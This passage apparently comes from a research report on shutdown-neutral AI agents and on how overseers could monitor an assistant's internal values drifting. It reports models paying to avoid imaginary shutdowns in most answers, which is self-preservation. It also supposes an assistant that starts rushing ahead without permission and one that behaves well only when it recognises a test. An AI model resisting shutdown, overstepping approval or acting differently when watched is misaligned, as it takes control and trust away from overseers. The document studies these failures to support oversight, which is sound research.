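| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

In the last two columns, paying raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. DReST reduced the rate of paying for every model, but a neutral agent would never pay, and these models still paid in about two-thirds or more of their answers on the main test. Added noise alone is unlikely to explain the reduction, because noise would push the rates towards 50 per cent and two of them fell slightly below it. The models also refused to pay in at least 92 per cent of answers when paying also lowered the expected score. However, they were only answering questions about imaginary shutdowns, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a capable agent would behave if it could really prevent one.

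### Whether the gap would close

The contract argument suggests that a POST agent might complete its preferences, because it prefers some short runs to others but ranks neither against the long ones. But the argument applies mainly to agents that look one step ahead. Petersen's theorem about options in separate classes is more encouraging for Thornley, because runs of different lengths form such classes. The agent can learn to pick the best run of each length and remain free to choose between lengths. The theorem fits less exactly when the agent chooses between gambles, because a neutral agent can compare many gambles that mix the same lengths.

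Ordinary training may be a greater threat to the division than the agent's own reasoning. Qwen3-14B had a randomness score of 0.23 before any fine-tuning, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions reduced it to 0.03. If a company trained a POST agent and later rewarded it for its total score, it could unintentionally teach the agent to favour longer runs. Researchers could test this by giving DReST models further ordinary training and measuring how quickly that preference appears.

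They would also need to distinguish a gap from indifference, since an indifferent agent may choose at random too. But an indifferent agent would do so only where the short and long runs happened to be equally good, and the scores varied from question to question. Random choices across most questions therefore suggest a gap. A small-improvement test that gradually raises the score for the long run would check this more directly.

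### What an overseer would track

The overseer can't rely on the office assistant's final choices to show that the balance between its parts is changing. Suppose the finishing shard's activation on an ordinary request starts at 0.3 and training raises it by 0.05 a month. With the earlier bids, the assistant still asks during the first seven months, then rushes in the eighth.

The overseer could detect the change sooner by measuring where the assistant places rushing on a preference scale from 0 (stopping) to 100 (asking). In the sixth month, for example, rushing is at 75, because the assistant would be indifferent between rushing and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of asking and a 25 per cent chance of stopping.

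| Month | Finishing shard's activation | First choice | Position of rushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | Ask | Below 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | Ask | 20 |
| 6 | 0.60 | Ask | 75 |
| 7 | 0.65 | Ask | 94 |
| 8 | 0.70 | Rush | Above 100 |

This measures the parts' relative influence but doesn't explain why that influence changed. To find out, the overseer could repeat the earlier test and force the network to attend to the cue that permission is needed. If the finishing shard's activation falls back to 0.3, something has been keeping the network from attending to the cue. If it stays at 0.7, training has changed how much each part counts.

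The rule that combines the parts can change too, such as from adding the bids to counting only the strongest. If the assistant switches from asking to stopping while the bids and activations stay the same, a change in the rule is the likely cause. The overseer can repeat the small-improvement test with procedures A, A+ and B after each round of training to see whether the assistant's preferences are becoming more complete.

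No single measure distinguishes the four courses, but together they give different patterns:

| Course | Relative influence | Combining rule | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger by agreement | Stops varying with context | Becomes a fixed compromise | Rises |
| Displacement | One part's falls towards zero, even with all cues in view | May stay the same | Rises |
| Persistence | Varies with context as before | Stays the same | Stays the same |
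| Defection | One part's falls, but recovers when researchers restore its cues | One part interferes with what another receives | May rise |

An assistant's preferences becoming more complete is a good sign if its parts have merged on fair terms, but a warning sign in a POST agent, because that agent's safety depends on gaps in its preferences.

All these measures could fail to detect value systematisation. An assistant that now asks for approval only to avoid complaints may have the same activations and make the same choices as before on every familiar request. The overseer would need new requests on which the old and new values lead to different choices, such as a contract that the manager would want to approve but will never check. If the assistant understands that these requests are tests, it may still ask, so the overseer should also look for its reason inside the network.
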